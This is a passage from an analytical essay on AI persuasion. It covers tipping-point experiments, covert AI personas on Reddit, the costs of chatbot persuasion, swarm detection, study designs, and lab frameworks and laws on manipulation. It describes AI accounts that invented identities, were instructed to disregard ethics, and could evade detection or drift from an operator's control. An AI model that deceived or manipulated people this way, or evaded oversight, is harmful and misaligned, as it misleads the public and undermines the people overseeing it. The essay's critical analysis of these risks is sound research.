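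Political opinions differ from names in ways that make tipping less likely. Nobody in the experiment cared what the face was called, and everybody had a financial reason to match their partner. Somebody who opposes abortion doesn't lose money when her neighbour disagrees. Centola and colleagues say that the 25 per cent tipping point isn't universal and that emotional commitment could make people more resistant to change. In their simulations, though, a bias towards the old convention raised the tipping point only slightly. *Social tipping points are probably overrated* argues that the experiment provides extremely little evidence about issues people care about.

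*Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) suggests that the threshold could also be much lower in some settings. This is hard to check against real cases because data on past social changes don't show which models can predict tipping, as VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* explains.

The experiment probably applies best to unwritten rules about what people say in public. People may face disapproval for using the wrong word for a group or defending an unpopular politician, so they have a reason to match what others say. Centola and colleagues mention reports that the Chinese government pays people to shift the tone of social media towards national pride. A swarm might use this kind of social pressure to silence supporters of the tram without changing their votes.

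Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models instead of people. Agents, usually in groups of 24, scored points for choosing the same letter as a random partner, and each remembered its last few rounds. They settled on a shared letter without central instruction. Committed agents could then overturn it, but the share required depended on the model and the letter, and was 2 per cent in one case and 67 per cent in another. Some groups abandoned a letter without any pressure.

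These groups contained no humans, so the results don't show how easily a swarm could tip human opinion. But they suggest that an operator might struggle to control a large swarm whose members talk to one another. After interacting, a group could strongly favour one letter even if its agents had individually chosen between the letters about equally often at first, so testing one persona wouldn't show how a thousand would behave. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms might shift their own norms and abandon their built-in constraints. Swarms might also drift away from the operator's message. The physicist Andrea Baronchelli is an author of both experiments and the swarm article, so the three sources are not fully independent.

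### Covert accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. For each post, AI models drafted 16 replies, another model picked the best, and an account posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts.

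The researchers' preprint is no longer available, but Reddit let the moderators release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts. In 43 per cent, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience. Some accounts posed as professionals or trauma survivors. About 75 per cent of the comments appealed to outside sources such as laws or studies, and 93 per cent contradicted or corrected the other person. Earlier studies of the same forum had found that most human counter-arguments contained no claim to authority.

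Jaidka and Ahmed also report that 46 per cent of comments targeted the other person's identity, but this is probably too high, because their examples include comments that merely mention teenagers or Americans. Their comparison with humans relies on other studies, which didn't use the same threads.

The field experiment is only weak evidence on persuasion. The accounts reportedly earned between 6 and 12 "deltas" each, which users award to someone who has changed their view. It is hard to say whether that is a lot without a count for comparable human commenters. The evidence is also limited because people who post on this forum have asked for counter-arguments. Jaidka and Ahmed studied what the AI wrote and did not measure its effect on readers.

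The experiment provides even less evidence on synthetic consensus, because its 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads. At most 17 threads could have contained more than one of these comments, so readers almost never saw several AI accounts agree. The experiment shows that AI personas can take part in a real community for months, but not that many of them together persuade better than one.

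The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators made it public on 26 April. Users had not consented to take part, and the forum banned undisclosed automation. Users also objected to the profiling and to the invented identities, some of which involved trauma. The agents' instructions were to disregard ethical implications. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The lead researcher received a formal warning. Some users pointed out that the researchers couldn't know whether the people they had persuaded were human.

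After the backlash, academics are unlikely to run another covert experiment. An operator who doesn't care about consent can still run one and keep the results private, so outsiders may know less about this kind of influence than the people who use it.

### How many people past operations reached

Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a campaign on Twitter around the 2016 American election, mostly with human staff. Schroeder and colleagues cite research which found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to its content, and that the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout may have missed.

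AI has since made such work cheaper, but that alone doesn't attract readers. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a 2024 Reuters report that OpenAI had stopped five attempts to use its models for deceptive activity, and note that campaigns with AI-written comments and fake personas can fail to attract much engagement. The Pravda network also has few human visitors, although that matters less if its content is meant for machines.

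The record of disclosed operations is a biased sample. An AI company can report only the misuse it notices on its own systems, so its reports wouldn't include an operator who runs an open model on private computers. Well-run swarms would also be harder to find than badly run ones. Still, the existence of covert operations isn't enough to show that they already have large effects.

### The price of attention

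In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of getting people to listen, a step most experiments skip. In two survey experiments with 10,417 Americans, chats with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos by human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, both raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later.

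They then calculated

cost per persuaded voter = cost per contact ÷ chance that a contact persuades

and tried three ways of recruiting people to chat. The second row of the table is an additional calculation from their figures.

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement, lowest expert estimate | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
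| YouTube advertisement, median expert estimate | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |
| Chat, recruited by an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chat, as above with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chat, recruited from a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because Chen and colleagues made very different assumptions about it and the video advertisement. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain outside the survey. The experts' median answer was 14 per cent, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. If both kept 14 per cent, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and a chat about $340 to $530. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, partly because people on the survey panel engaged with it more than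 people who came from Meta.

The paid advertisement for the chatbot on Meta reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot would win about 57,000 votes if half of all American adults saw the advertisement. That is more than the 21,000 they estimate for a month of YouTube advertisements, so their figures don't fully support their conclusion that advertisements scale much better than the chatbot. Both numbers are small for the United States, though either could decide a very close state.

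Newer models are more persuasive once someone is listening. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by three of the same researchers, reports two experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. In the first, in August 2025, chats with four then-current models raised support for the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. On the minimum wage, the chats raised support by 13.6 points and the advertisement by 5.9, but the advertisement figure came from the earlier study because a technical fault had left participants with a blank page. The second experiment tested later models and did not include an advertisement.

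This is evidence against the view that chatbots are no better than ordinary campaigning, but it does less to remove the limit on attention. If a newer model's lasting effect were 50% larger, the $74 in the table would fall to about $49. Running the model accounted for only five cents of the $3.68 cost per conversation, so a free and much faster model would save almost nothing.

A swarm could avoid this cost by commenting where people are already reading. Suppose a comment costs one cent and 20 people read it. If such comments permanently persuaded one reader in 100,000, each persuaded voter would cost $50. No survey experiment of a practical size could detect such a small effect, and the true effect could be zero. Both studies name flooding social media as a channel they didn't test.

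### Rivals and removals

Campaigns also have opponents. If the bus company's personas move opinion two points against the tram and the tram builder's personas move it two points in favour, the average doesn't change. The appearance of consensus also disappears, because a resident who sees 30 voices on each side learns only that people disagree. Competition like this may help explain why real campaigns achieve so little. Chen and colleagues describe the effects of real-world persuasion as often minimal, citing a review of 49 field experiments on campaign contact in general elections.

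Rival campaigns cancel out only if they reach the same people at about the same time and with similar force. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that honest groups could match a malicious swarm, because such groups won't impersonate people and because outrage often spreads better than calm argument. Timing may matter more. If one side gets a working swarm three weeks before a referendum and the other side needs two months to respond, the first swarm can have its full effect before the other side responds. That would look like a jump even if the advantage disappeared by the next vote. On many small local questions, nobody funds an opposing campaign.

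Platforms can remove the personas, and this hurts a swarm more than it hurt older bots, because each account it loses took months to build. If a platform finds 10 per cent of the accounts every week, only about a third remain after ten weeks. Size is a weakness too, since detection usually relies on finding accounts that behave too alike, and a swarm of n accounts contains

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

pairs that might give it away. A hundred accounts form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form nearly 500,000. Language models can vary the wording, slang and posting times, but the accounts still have to push the same view, or there is no consensus to fake.

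Platforms have mixed incentives to detect fake accounts. The accounts inflate the activity figures on which advertising revenue depends, but users may leave if they think they are talking to machines. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to keep the problem at a tolerable level rather than eliminate it.

### Where these limits could fail

Limited attention would constrain persuasion least if people sought out the persuader. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the main chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Whoever controls such a system doesn't need to buy an audience, and neither does a swarm whose text ends up in the system's answers. Planting text this way would probably work best on obscure subjects. A few hundred copied pages would be lost among millions about a national election, but might outnumber everything else written about one town's tram.

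Removing AI personas would stop working if investigators could not tell them from people even by comparing many accounts. An operator could also rent or steal accounts with a real history, or pay residents to let an AI post for them. Platforms could respond by making people prove who they are, but this would also shut out some honest users.

Several of these limits are already weak in small groups. A council committee reads the letters it receives, and a forum moderator reads the complaints. The agent in AISI's test had to persuade only one open-source maintainer, whose job included reading its messages. In a group that small, five polite strangers asking for the same change may look like a majority, and they give a detector only ten pairs to compare. A bystander warned that maintainer, but a small project or a parish council may have nobody else watching.

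## How the untested settings are measured and regulated

Nobody has tested whether five polite AI personas could sway a parish council, or whether an AI companion could sway a voter who has used it for three years. An experiment able to detect a jump in such settings would need many sessions, because effects that build up over time can't appear in one. Participants would need to trust the AI already and be unaware of its goal, since knowing it would put them on guard. They would also have to make a choice that required them to give something up. Researchers would then have to contact them again months after the last session, because a shift that fades within a week would do little to help someone win a vote months later.

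### What researchers can do instead

Much of this conflicts with research ethics. Participants should know what they are agreeing to, so the goal cannot be entirely secret. Deliberately building trust can leave them attached to a system that the researchers then switch off. If the final choice has high stakes, successful manipulation does real harm.

One substitute is a harmless request, such as installing the app in the romance-scam experiment. To learn how far compliance carries over to costlier requests, researchers could ask participants for 10p, £1 or £5 of their bonus, but using the results to predict compliance with a £20,000 request would still be guesswork.

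Participants can also agree that the AI may try to influence them at some point during the month, without learning when or about what until the researchers explain everything afterwards. This warning may make them more suspicious than ordinary users, and people who dislike the idea won't sign up. To see how much suspicion matters, researchers could repeat the warning to a random half of participants before the last week. If the reminder cut the effect from 8 points to 4, the effect on people who were never warned would probably be above 8.

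Logs of real use cover relationships that no laboratory could create, but they have no control group. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations also couldn't follow a user across conversations. A company could create a control group by releasing an update to a random sample of users first. Those users haven't agreed to let anyone persuade them, though, so this method is suitable only for measuring the side effects of changes the company was going to make anyway.

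Simulated people are the cheapest substitute for human participants, but tests with them mainly show whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that in August 2025 several leading models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on clearly harmful ones. Measuring attempts is still useful, because a model that refuses to argue for terrorism is safer than one that agrees, however persuasive either would be.

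### One, five and twenty sessions

A feasible experiment could use harmless choices and participants who consent to unspecified persuasion. Suppose 9,000 people agree to use an AI assistant on weekdays, and researchers randomly assign them to one, five or twenty sessions, all ending in the same week. For half of each group, the assistant helps with whatever the person wants and briefly argues for a local policy in every session. For the other half, the control group, it never mentions the policy.

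If the first session adds e points and each later one adds q times as much as the one before, the total after n sessions is

e × (1 − qⁿ) ÷ (1 − q)

or simply e × n if q is exactly 1. The table assumes that the first session adds one point, which is less than in most experiments because the assistant spends most of its time on other things.

| Pattern | 1 session | 5 sessions | 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
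| Levelling off (q = 0.8) | 1.0 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Additive (q = 1) | 1.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Accelerating (q = 1.05) | 1.0 | 5.5 | 33.1 |

The additive and accelerating patterns are only half a point apart after five sessions but 13 points apart after twenty, so a study that stopped after a week would miss the difference. If trust mattered only above some threshold, the three groups might show 0, 0 and 15 points. Researchers would then need more groups, with perhaps ten and fifteen sessions, to find where the rise began.

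The groups with fewer sessions need more people, because using their results to predict the twenty-session result multiplies any error. If changes in individual opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, a group with 2,000 people in each half has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 1.2 points. Multiplying a one-session result by 20 increases that margin to about 25 points, which makes the prediction useless. Multiplying a five-session result by four gives a margin of about 5 points, which is small enough to tell the three patterns apart even if the twenty-session group has only 500 people in each half. The whole experiment would take 44,000 conversations, not many more than the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots.

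If the people most irritated by the assistant's politics drop out, the remaining participants will make the group look more persuaded than it was. The researchers would therefore have to ask everyone for a final rating, including people who quit in the first week. They would also let everyone give part of a bonus to a campaign for or against the policy, and ask again six months later.

The effects of repetition and trust would still be mixed. To separate them, researchers could add the test outlined for companions, with one more group that uses the assistant for other things for nineteen sessions and hears about the policy only in the twentieth.

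This design suits companions and sycophantic assistants better than the other two settings. To test an agent, researchers could give it three weeks to get a consenting volunteer to reschedule a meeting, and compare the result with that of a single polite email. Testing coordinated personas would require closed forums in which some participants see one persona and others see twenty. Because people on the same forum influence one another, researchers would have to randomise whole forums. Twenty forums of 50 people could then provide little more information than 20 separate observations, which makes such a study expensive.

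### DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it had added harmful manipulation to its framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The company's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

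Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) gives the current definition. A model reaches the level if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" through its interactions with people, in settings that DeepMind has identified as high-stakes. The expected result must also be extra harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. DeepMind labels the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

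The plural "interactions" allows for influence that builds up over months. But the framework does not quantify "substantially", and it treats manipulation as misuse, which requires a threat actor using the model. That could include an operator who uses companions or personas to manipulate the public, but it excludes unintended sycophancy. An agent that starts deceiving people on its own is closer to what DeepMind's separate rules for misaligned models cover.

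For a model at this level, DeepMind recommends security against insiders and well-resourced criminals who might steal it, but nothing that would slow innovation much. It reasons that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. Assuming gradual harm is reasonable for a propaganda campaign that takes years, but less so for a provider that changes five million AI companions two weeks before a referendum.

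The framework also has alert thresholds, which should flag a model before its successors can reach the critical level. If the critical level were an effect of 30 points, the alert were at 24, and each new model gained 3 points, DeepMind would have about two generations to prepare. But a new training method that added 10 points at once could take a model from 23 to 33 between tests, and the alert would come too late. DeepMind says it may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up, but it would have to notice the faster progress first.

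Updates to an existing model could more easily avoid a full assessment. DeepMind decides whether an update needs one based partly on the model's size and general benchmark scores. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o suggests that post-training can make a model several points more persuasive without making it larger. DeepMind might miss such a change unless it also runs a quick manipulation test, which its framework permits but doesn't require. Version 3.1 of the framework added a lower tier for less extreme risks, but not for manipulation.

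### How DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people in Britain, much like the earlier policy studies. Of these, 421 chatted with a model that had a list of manipulative techniques it could use, and 189 read cards.

Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the cards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than the older model, but DeepMind found no significant difference in how much the two influenced people. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold, but didn't say in the report how large an effect would have reached that threshold.

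The test could have missed a moderate improvement. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, a rise in petition signatures from 40 to 46 per cent would probably not have been statistically significant. A jump to 60 per cent almost certainly would have been, so the result is better evidence against a large jump than against steady growth.

Each participant had one conversation, and the report describes no follow-up. DeepMind also had outside testers send the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism. They counted openly harmful replies, which doesn't measure whether a friendly model gains influence over a month. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its manipulation studies as the foundation for how it tests its models, so it has probably tested later Gemini models in similar single conversations.

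### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. The first version of the framework had listed it as one of four risk categories, with grades from "low" to "critical". The company now handles persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

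OpenAI gave two reasons: it considers many persuasion risks to be problems for society as a whole, and it says they don't meet the framework's definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if AI had caused all of the $7.2 billion in cryptocurrency investment fraud reported to the FBI in 2025, the loss would be far below the financial threshold. But the harm from a stolen election has no obvious measure in deaths or dollars, so the definition largely excludes political harm, however likely it is.

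The framework also requires that a tracked risk be measurable and that its harm be immediate or irreversible. Persuasion is hard to measure, but OpenAI created a separate group of research categories partly for abilities that need better tests. These include nuclear risks and long-range autonomy, which covers agents that carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, using social engineering where necessary. Persuasion is not among them, so the framework covers an agent's skill at manipulating people only as a means to another kind of harm.

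*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported reactions to the company's decision to drop persuasion from that framework. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, objected that persuasion may be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks from their frameworks just as models come close to posing them. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than helping someone build a chemical weapon.

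The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive" and cited an assessment from OpenAI's own o3 model that recommended restoring the category. A chatbot's agreement is weak evidence because it may be sycophantic.

The anonymous researcher's point about testing has some merit. Monitoring after release covers real users over many sessions, which testing before release doesn't. But investigators looking for misuse will find a customer running a propaganda network more easily than a small change in what millions of ordinary users believe. They would need a control group to detect that change, because it wouldn't be visible in any single conversation.

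In 2026, OpenAI again addressed manipulation, this time in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk. It defines three tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI again prefers monitoring after release to tests before it. The company promises to update its risk report on a model covered by EU law if new uses materially increase the risk. That could apply when an assistant becomes a companion, but without tiers there is no agreed point at which the assistant's influence would count as too much.

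OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the rewrite followed concerns about the cyber abilities of a new model, Astra. No published version appears to have restored persuasion to the framework. In October, OpenAI reorganised its rules for model behaviour around five values, including human agency, which means that models should help users make their own decisions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admits its current models don't fully follow the new rules yet.

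Anthropic's counterpart to these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, had no threshold for persuasion in its October 2024 version. Anthropic acknowledged there that highly persuasive models could be risky, but considered the ability too poorly understood to make commitments about it. Anthropic's persuasion experiment that year measured how people's views changed after reading one written argument, so it didn't cover repeated contact either.

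### What the law reaches

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, though it is unclear whether loneliness counts as such a situation.

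The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with other parts of the AI Act. The final code lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament had feared a draft made testing for such risks optional. The final code specifically mentions undetectable influence over several turns of conversation, though several turns can still fit into one session.

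China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft, which the country's internet regulator published in December 2025, covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. It banned them from using "emotional traps" to push users into unreasonable decisions, and required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

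California and New York have companion chatbot laws that require companies to tell users in certain circumstances that they are talking to an AI, and to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither law restricts what a companion may say about a referendum. California's definition of a companion chatbot includes the ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, which most persuasion tests leave out.

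| Rule | Agents | Companions | Coordinated personas | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | If manipulative and seriously harmful | If manipulative and seriously harmful | If manipulative and seriously harmful | Doubtful if unintended |
| EU Code of Practice | Through developers' risk assessments | Through developers' risk assessments | Through developers' risk assessments | Only as part of wider manipulation |
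| China's rules (draft) | Only if human-like and emotional | Yes | Unclear | Only in human-like services |
| California and New York | No | Yes, but not their political influence | No | No |

Article 5 has the widest reach, but it may be hard to enforce against slow influence. Enforcement requires showing that a user made a decision she would not otherwise have made, and a transcript of her conversations can't prove that. A company could find out how many decisions an update changed by testing it on a random sample of users. But it would have little reason to publish unfavorable results, and none of these rules expressly requires it to run such tests.
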